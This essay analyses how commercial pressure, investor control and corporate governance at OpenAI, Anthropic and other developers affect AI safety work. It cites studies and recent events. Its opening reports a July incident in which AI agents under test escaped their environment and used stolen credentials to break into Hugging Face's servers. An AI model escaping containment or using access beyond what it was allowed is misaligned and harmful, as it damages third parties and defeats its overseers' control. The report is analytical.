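Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dispute arose from a July incident in which AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August.

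The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outsiders. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had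 carefully removed sensitive details from what he shared.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the researchers had allegedly given confidential information to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that, but it has not published the details.

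The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly right. The researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule while doing something valuable for safety, and OpenAI could have enforced a genuine rule more harshly against people who had become inconvenient. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but calls it reasonable, given OpenAI's record, to suspect a pretext until the company shows otherwise. That record includes the reported 2024 dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking information, described in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The record justifies suspicion, but it doesn't establish what happened with these three researchers.

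The dispute also does not prove that money was the motive. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, but a nonprofit that held dangerous information would have confidentiality rules too, and might dismiss people for breaking them.

The effect on the remaining staff depends less on the motive. An employee who sees a colleague lose a job after working closely with an evaluator will share less with evaluators, whatever the colleague actually did. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess the limits. It also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Clear rules would do it very little commercial harm, since they could protect its training methods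 and still tell employees what they may discuss.

METR and Redwood felt a similar pressure. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report on the incident. The two evaluators told Reuters that they had also edited its structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but that the changes removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They admitted, though, that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in had affected their judgement about what to write and redact. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access may limit what it publishes without being asked.

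### Companies that give their models away

Contrary to the secrecy argument, some companies release open weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify a model. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, then one of the strongest open models. Stanford HAI finds that unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025, after paid access over the internet.

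A company can have good commercial reasons to release its model's weights. Foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company can run Moonshot's model on their own machines. Outside programmers build tools for it and find its faults, and the publicity helps with hiring. But any cloud company can then sell the same model without having paid to train it, which pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. A developer with the best model loses a lot of revenue this way. A developer that is somewhat behind loses less, because customers wouldn't have paid much extra for its model anyway, and it may gain by making the leader's product harder to sell at a high price. In August 2025, OpenAI released open-weight models but kept its best ones for paying customers, which is consistent with this reasoning.

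Whether a company releases its models openly also depends on what it sells. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that releasing Meta's Llama models did not undercut its revenue, because selling access to models was not its business. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. His concern may well have been sincere, but by then Meta was also spending far more on AI staff and data centres, which gave it more reason to charge for the results. If training costs keep growing as they have, companies that release weights today will come under the same pressure to charge, unless they have another line of business or a government to cover the costs.

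Developers can also release a model's weights and still keep their methods secret. Open weights let others use the model and study its behaviour, but they don't show how the developer made it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, average 30 on the transparency index, below the average for all companies.

### Whether openness makes a race safer

If commercial money makes developers secretive, cooperation suffers, but more openness would not necessarily make AI safer. In the best-known analysis of this question, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom expects openness to do good in the short term by spreading useful technology quickly. He has doubts about openness in the last stage of a race to very advanced AI, when the leader may need to stop and make its system safe.

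Suppose the leading developer is 12 months ahead and needs six months for safety work. It can pause for that work and still finish first. If everyone has been publishing everything, its lead may be only two months, and a six-month pause would let a rival that might take less care finish first. Openness keeps competitors close together, which removes the time a careful leader could have spent on safety. It also brings more competitors into the race, since a newcomer can start from what others have published.

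Bostrom also describes an effect in the other direction. In a passage quoted in *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI*, he argues that developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of AI, even if they lose the race, have less motive for "prioritizing speed over safety" and can cooperate more easily. In terms of the race models, openness shrinks the prize for winning by making the winner's knowledge available to the losers. In the limiting case of Gan's model, developers publish everything immediately and there is no contest.

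Bostrom's second effect requires much more than publishing methods. A loser can share in the benefits only if it can afford to use what it learns, and a published training method is of little use to a company without tens of billions of dollars for chips. Openness about methods could therefore intensify the race among the few developers rich enough to use them, while doing little to reassure everyone else. Bostrom is more favourable to openness about safety techniques and developers' goals. Safety techniques help whoever wins, and a developer that can see its rivals' goals has less reason to fear the worst of them.

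Secrecy might slow the race. Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that a pullback in open research and shortages of components such as memory chips were limiting how fast AI could advance. Albergotti suggests that such limits may act as natural guardrails. But nobody chose the resulting pace, and developers who hide their methods from each other also find it harder to agree on a better one.

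### Evidence from the life sciences

Nobody can observe what AI developers would have published without commercial money, but researchers have measured its effect in biology and medicine, where some scientists have ties to industry and others don't. For *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997), David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed 3,394 life scientists at the 50 American universities that received the most funding from the National Institutes of Health, and 2,167 replied. About 20% of respondents said they had delayed publication by more than six months at least once in three years. Their reasons included applying for a patent, protecting a scientific lead, and slowing the spread of unwelcome results. About 9% said they had refused to share results with other university scientists.

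After adjusting for other differences between the scientists, Blumenthal and colleagues found that research ties with industry raised the odds of such a delay by a factor of 1.34, and taking part in commercialising one's own research raised them by a factor of 3.15. For a scientist with a 15% chance of delaying publication, these factors would raise the chance to about 19% and 36% respectively. Company funding for the laboratory therefore mattered much less than a stake in the product. Many employees of AI developers hold shares in the company, which puts them closer to the scientists who commercialised their research.

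An earlier paper from the group, *Participation of Life-Science Faculty in Research Relationships with Industry* (1996), found that 14.5% of scientists with industry funding said their work had produced trade secrets, compared with 4.7% of those without. *Data Withholding in Genetics and the Other Life Sciences* (2006) found that 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists admitted to some form of withholding in the previous three years, and industry ties were again associated with more withholding.

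German studies had similar results. *Delay and Secrecy* (2015), by Dirk Czarnitzki, Christoph Grimpe and Andrew Toole, found that academics with industry sponsors were more likely to report delays in publishing or outright secrecy. *Access to Research Inputs* (2015), by Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Maikel Pellens, surveyed 837 German scientists across several fields. Those with industry funding were twice as likely to refuse requests for data or materials, while outside funding in general made no difference. This suggests that the source of the money has an effect beyond the amount.

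These surveys can't establish that money caused the secrecy. Companies prefer to fund scientists with commercially valuable results, who would have more to hide even without the funding. Scientists may also withhold more than they admit.

Heidi Williams avoided several of these problems in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), a study of the company Celera. Around 2001, Celera had sequenced some human genes before the publicly funded Human Genome Project did. It let academics use its data for research but made companies buy a licence to sell products based on it. Celera lost this control over each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, which happened for all of them by the end of 2003. Williams compared 1,682 such genes with genes that had been public from the start, and followed individual genes as they became free to use. Celera's restrictions reduced later research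 and product development by about 20 to 30%, even though they lasted at most about two years.

The Celera study is the strongest evidence that commercial control of knowledge slows other people's work, and it concerned data that Celera allowed outsiders to see. AI developers often keep their methods entirely private, so the effect on outside research could be larger. It could also be smaller, because AI methods leak through staff and products in ways that gene sequences did not, and they go out of date faster. Bhaven Sampat and Williams later found, in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), that patents on human genes had little or no effect on later research on average. But patents make the invention more public than Celera's contracts did, and AI developers depend mostly on secrecy.

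The surveys apply less directly to AI developers because they studied academics whose careers depended on publishing. Financial motives had to overcome their strong habit of openness, and about 80% of the scientists in the 1997 survey still reported no long delay. Developers' employees work under confidentiality agreements from the first day, and their employer decides what they may publish. A comparable financial motive should therefore have more effect in AI, at least on capability research. No such measurement exists for safety research, where a loss of 20 to 30% would have the opposite consequence because it would slow the work developers need to go faster safely.

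## How much say investors have over a developer's decisions

Some investors influence a developer through voting shares, which let them elect the directors who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. Other investors have no votes but can refuse to fund the next data centre, and a developer that will run out of cash in six months has to take their wishes seriously. A company's legal documents can limit the formal control that votes give, but dependence on the next round of funding is harder to limit because no document can oblige new investors to pay.

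Investors can also attach conditions to the money they promise. When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, it kept the right to cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its legal structure by the end of the year. A company that supplies compute has similar leverage over a developer with nowhere else to train its models.

Employees who own shares can add to the pressure from inside. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to a fifth of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. An employee who reached that limit still held at least $8 million in shares, and so had a strong personal interest in the company's next valuation.

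### OpenAI's first two structures

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no owners. Its donors had no votes, and its directors' duty was to its mission of making AGI benefit humanity. Donors still had influence because they could stop giving. According to OpenAI, when its leaders discussed starting a company in 2017, Musk asked for majority ownership, control of the board and the post of chief executive, and he withheld funding during the talks. OpenAI turned him down, which was easier because another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries.

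The company OpenAI set up in 2019 could take investment, but the nonprofit's board controlled it. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

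A profit cap can change how much risk an investor wants a developer to take. Suppose an investor put in $10 million, and the stake would be worth $2 billion if OpenAI developed AGI slowly. If OpenAI hurried, the stake would have an even chance of being worth $10 billion or nothing. Without a cap, hurrying is worth $5 billion on average, so the investor prefers it. With a cap of 100 times the investment, the investor can never get more than $1 billion. Going slowly pays that for certain and hurrying pays it only half the time, so the investor prefers going slowly.

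The cap gives investors a reason to prefer caution only when the safer outcome would already bring returns near or above the cap. In 2019 a hundredfold return was a remote prospect, so the cap gave them little reason to prefer caution.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do this without any investor's consent. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and heard about the decision only shortly before the public did.

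Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers that ran its models. Semafor reported that OpenAI had so far received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, much of it as computing credit. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

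Altman was chief executive again within five days. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and the staff to bring him back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

The board had complete formal control and still lost, because most of OpenAI's value lay in staff who could leave. Money probably wasn't the only reason staff sided with Altman. Many admired him, and the directors never clearly explained what he had done wrong, so a board that explained itself better might have kept more of them on its side. But a board that ordered a long pause would face the same danger. Staff who disagreed could continue the work at a rival, and OpenAI would then lose its researchers without slowing the field much.

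### The end of the profit cap

OpenAI's investors next attached conditions to their funding. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years, and SoftBank set its own condition in March 2025. By then, OpenAI had proposed a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Under the original plan, the nonprofit would have held shares in the new company without controlling it.

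The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, had to be satisfied before OpenAI could go ahead. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the conversion in October on these terms:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation gets more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.
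- Shares are ordinary ones with no limit on returns, which ended the profit cap.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model.

Investors gained a good deal when the cap on their profits was removed. Under the old structure, all profits beyond investors' limits belonged to the nonprofit. Under the new one, about $74 of every extra $100 in value went to shareholders other than the Foundation, before any bonus shares it receives. In exchange, the Foundation got a share of the value from the first dollar, which is worth more than the old arrangement if AGI is only moderately profitable. But the old cap would have weakened investors' interest in the very large profits that are most likely to make a race dangerous.

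The investors did not get the change in control that OpenAI had first proposed. In 2023 they could defeat the board by helping OpenAI's staff leave, but that threat did not work against the attorneys general, whose agreement OpenAI needed. Because the attorneys general could block the transaction, they protected the mission better than the board had with its power to dismiss the chief executive.

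It is less certain that the Foundation would use its powers against the company, because nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the conversion. The agreement could also change. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, it would be no surprise if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

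Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued in 2024 over its move towards profit, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charity he helped to start. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury in Oakland took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims on 18 May 2026. Musk had three years to sue, and the jury thought he had known about the restructuring plans by 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). He said he would appeal, according to PBS (2026).

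Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026) notes that jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had misused donations or broken their promises. The verdict therefore doesn't vindicate the conversion, but it shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce a mission that a company changes in stages. OpenAI took investors in 2019 and dropped the profit cap six years later. A donor who sues at the first step can show little harm, but may miss the deadline to sue by waiting until the harm is clear.

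### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, and they divided control differently. Most of the board is elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees who cannot have a financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) sets out the original plan, in which the trust would choose one of five directors, then two, then three. The trust now chooses four of seven, according to *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026).

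The founders added a second layer of protection before the listing. They own only about a tenth of the company between them, so public investors could have outvoted them. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special share for the founders, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. The result is five classes of shares:

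| Class | Who holds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

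The election of Anthropic's other three directors counts as a general matter, so the founders can choose all three. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth over $100 billion, but neither can use it to elect a director. Their influence over Anthropic comes mainly from the computing power they supply.

The founders have to act together to use their power. Each has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, and if they can't form a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A holders, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes. A serious disagreement among the founders could therefore leave a decision to the public investors. The founders' control starts to lapse once their company has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After a further 450 days, Anthropic buys the share back for nothing. Other events, such as the dissolution of the founders' company, can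 also end their control.

The trust would keep its seats after that, and public investors would elect the rest of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only about a third of the directors at a time.

The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap for its 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, when worried customers were asking whether Anthropic could have a crisis like OpenAI's. But the trust elects a majority of the directors, and a board can replace a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that something similar could happen at Anthropic.

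Shareholders can also change the trust's powers. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, according to a Harvard Law paper that Fortune describes. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, this required 85% of the voting power from November 2025, though an alternative route depended on 75% of the founders' voting stock. The final prospectus sets separate conditions for amending the trust's share. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's first public filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

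If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and staff could vote together to change the trust that is supposed to restrain them. In a repeat of November 2023, the staff would therefore not need to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. Outside investors could not change the trust without the founders, so it offers strong protection against them but rather weak protection against a mistake that Anthropic's own leaders and staff make together.

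The choice of trustees matters as well. The four in office in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. People with these backgrounds may well be better at resisting commercial pressure than at judging whether a model is dangerous, and they would need to do both to sensibly order a delay.

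### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This duty makes it harder for a shareholder to win a lawsuit over a delayed product. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports. But Delaware law, which governs the company, doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, so directors who release a model early can also argue they struck a reasonable balance.

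Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance between profit and public benefit, so people whom an unsafe model might harm cannot sue under this rule unless they own shares. Delaware requires shareholders who sue to hold at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the price of Anthropic's offering, 2% of its outstanding shares would have cost about $22 billion. The listing therefore allowed thousands of investors to sue who could not have met the 2% requirement, though they can sue over lost profits as easily as over neglected safety.

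A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Musk's xAI started as one in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. Since 2020, Delaware has let a simple majority of shareholders drop it unless the company's charter requires a larger vote. OpenAI must consider only its mission in safety decisions because two attorneys general insisted on safeguards, and this duty is stricter than the usual balancing rule.

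Before the listing, Axios suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because of its public purpose. Any such discount was too small to stop Anthropic from selling the shares above its proposed price range. Investors may expect the company's public purpose to be compatible with its profits most of the time.

### When protecting managers protects safety

Founders with extra votes are common in technology. Of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Lichtenberg adds that since 1980 such technology companies have returned about 19 percentage points more than comparable shares over their first three years. The extra votes may not be the cause, because founders who can demand them tend to run the most sought-after companies, but the record helps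 explain why investors accept them.

These votes make a developer safer only if its founders want more caution than its investors do. At Meta, the reverse was true. Zuckerberg's special shares protect him from other shareholders, and Meta spent years resisting activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve these concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors with more votes might have made Meta act sooner.

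Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's leaders will accept a commercial loss on principle. In February 2026 they refused to allow the US government every lawful use of the company's models, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the courts have since disagreed about the designation. The founders did not yet have their special share, so their refusal did not depend on it.

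A developer gives up less by refusing a customer than by letting a rival get ahead. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that models were safe and under human control. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to very little slowing unless the rest of the industry slows too. Both statements could be sincere, because although the special share protects the founders from impatient shareholders, founders who control every vote can still fear that a less careful developer will overtake them.

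The founders' own wealth also remains exposed to the share price. Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of this, which would leave about $4 billion. A fall in the share price would therefore still cost the founders a great deal and reduce what they could give to causes they care about.

### Whether a stock market listing adds pressure

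OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. On 11 September, Altman ruled out going public that year, telling Fortune that safety concerns made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". He also said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Anthropic went ahead with its listing two months later, although Amodei was also calling for slower development.

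Altman also had financial reasons to wait. Ma points out that OpenAI was already considering a delay in June, after SpaceX's shares rose on their debut and then dropped quickly, and that markets were still unsettled in September. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*, OpenAI's finance chief had told staff in August that the company would probably list in 2027, or sooner if business kept improving. The delay is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would give up much money for safety, but Altman's claim about listed companies could still be right.

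Research on ordinary companies mostly supports him. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly at listed companies, for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Safety research is similarly easy to cut, because its cost shows up this quarter and its benefit may never be visible.

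Executives' answers might not match what they do, so workplace injury rates are more persuasive evidence. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), found higher injury rates when companies just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than when they missed them or beat them comfortably. This suggests that some managers met forecasts by overworking staff or skimping on safety. Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw, in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought listed companies and took them off the stock market. New owners change many things at once, so leaving the market may not explain the whole improvement.

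Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) deals better with the problem that companies choose when to list. It compares companies that completed a listing with others that filed for one and withdrew, using swings in the Nasdaq index just after filing. A market fall can make a company withdraw but has little to do with the quality of its future research. Companies that listed produced patents with about 40% fewer citations than if they had stayed private, and many of their best inventors left. They also bought more technology from outside. For a developer, listing could equally mean less ambitious safety research or slower progress in capability.

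Unlike shareholders in the companies these studies describe, Anthropic's public shareholders can't replace the board, so its managers can miss a forecast without losing their jobs. They still have to keep staff whose pay depends on the share price. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so many of them now watch the price daily. Most employees must wait up to 180 days to sell their remaining shares.

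Staying private would not free OpenAI from investors either. Private investors can ask for special terms and refuse the next round, and OpenAI was losing more than $10 billion a quarter when it sought new money that autumn. Anthropic's shareholders can sell their shares to each other, but they can't take back the $79.4 billion it raised from them. A listing might make a developer with large losses less dependent on the next round, even though it makes managers more attentive to quarterly results. Altman's claim is most convincing for a company that could finance a pause without public or private investors, which OpenAI can't yet do.

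### Money from a parent, and money without a product

Google DeepMind doesn't raise money from outside investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and covered its losses for years, including by writing off £1.1 billion of its debt in 2019. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders asked for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, but that Google ended the talks in 2021. A parent company has more formal control than a group of venture investors because it owns the whole company and can reorganise it at will.

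Google's profits at first allowed it to be cautious. It had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it from the public partly out of concern about false and offensive answers. ChatGPT then threatened Google's search business, its main source of profit. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, within four months, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to move faster. Google's source of money had not changed, but waiting now put it at risk.

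Meta funds its AI work with advertising revenue, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so neither lenders nor shareholders could force him to race other developers. He has still spent enormous sums to catch up, so his independence from investors did not slow Meta down.

Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid customers as well. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, started it in 2024 with two colleagues and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. The founders promised this would insulate safety and progress from short-term commercial pressures. Investors had given it about $3 billion by late 2025, roughly a fortieth of OpenAI's round the following March. It released no product in that time, so its funding did affect its behaviour, but it also published almost none of its research.

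When a company has no sales figures, investors have to rely on its founders' reputations, and founders can leave. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and, when Sutskever refused, hired his co-founder Daniel Gross. That November, Sutskever said the company might release something before superintelligence after all, if the work took a long time or if people needed to see powerful AI in use. Neither reason had much to do with investors, but if the work takes a long time, the company will need more money, and new investors could ask for the products its first ones agreed to do without.

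## What commercial pressure has done to safety work

Anthropic would lose sales if it released a model late, even though its founders can outvote impatient shareholders and its cash would cover several years of bills. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Developers do much of their safety testing in the last weeks before a release, so extra testing tends to delay the products that earn most of the money.

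### What a late release costs

The 80% figure overstates the cost of a delay, because customers routinely move to the newest version, but most would have kept paying for the old one for another month. Revenue growth gives a better estimate. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 14% a month, to $17 billion. If all of that growth had come a month later, revenue for the quarter would have been about $15 billion, or $2 billion less. Even that difference probably overstates the cost, because some of the growth came from customers finding more uses for models they already had. But the cost could be higher if a rival released something better during the delay.

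Falling prices add to the pressure. Yeni Şafak cites figures from the research firm Morningstar showing that the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, or about 15% a month. At that rate, a developer that delayed a model's release by three months would launch it after prices had fallen by nearly 40%. Prices for the best models have fallen more slowly than this average. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by only 20% in September, although OpenAI had cut its prices fivefold in July.

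Rushing can also reduce sales. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to users disliking several new versions of Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Commercial pressure therefore favours testing that makes a model pleasant and dependable to use, but it gives developers much less reason to test for rare or distant dangers, because customers wouldn't notice whether that testing had been done.

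Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. It also warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These warnings show that Anthropic considers the conflict between safety and speed serious enough to matter to shareholders. They are not evidence that it has cut corners, because lawyers try to list every possible risk in a prospectus.

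Stopping customers from misusing its models is one kind of safety work that can reduce Anthropic's revenue. In the same filing, the company estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of about $33 billion. Some of these customers broke only commercial rules, and a fair investigation takes time, but Anthropic keeps earning from them while it investigates, so it would lose money by enforcing its rules faster.

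### What the written policies allow if a rival is careless

Since 2023, developers have published safety policies that commit them in advance to certain precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both define levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and set out the safeguards that each level requires. A promise of this kind is most useful when keeping it is expensive, which is when a rival seems about to get ahead. Both companies have made their promises more dependent on what rivals do:

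| Policy | Main promise | If a rival goes ahead without similar safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless project, and after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 and 2025 | Much the same, with less quantitative thresholds | May lower the safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
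| Anthropic, February 2026 | Publish safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | No general promise to pause alone |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Release no model rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, and stop developing any rated above "high" | No provision |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Have sufficient safeguards before releasing a model with "high" capability | May lower the safeguards, under conditions |

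OpenAI's 2025 clause lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. Before lowering them, OpenAI must confirm the release and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

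This reasoning works fairly well for misuse. If criminals can already get help with malware from one model, a second model that offers the same help adds little danger. It doesn't work for loss of control, because each uncontrolled model adds its own chance of disaster. If two models each have an independent 5% chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is nearly 10%, so the first developer's carelessness doesn't justify the second's. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also easy to meet if the rival has hardly any safeguards. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI. The newer clause applies to a careless rival and moves OpenAI's standards towards that rival's.

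Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has a similar provision. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

Anthropic went furthest in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It added that some future safeguards might be impossible without collective action across the industry, an admission that *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) describes as unusual for a company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that commitments by one company made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and denied that Anthropic was giving in to the market. According to Time, Anthropic would now delay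 development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

In June, Anthropic said again that it would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same, this time in a report on AI that builds AI, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts roughly this, since a firm in a race often can't gain by slowing down alone. But Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the original promise in 2023. It had hoped that rivals would copy its policy and that governments would then turn the policies into law. Rivals did publish policies, but binding rules came slowly and remained weak.

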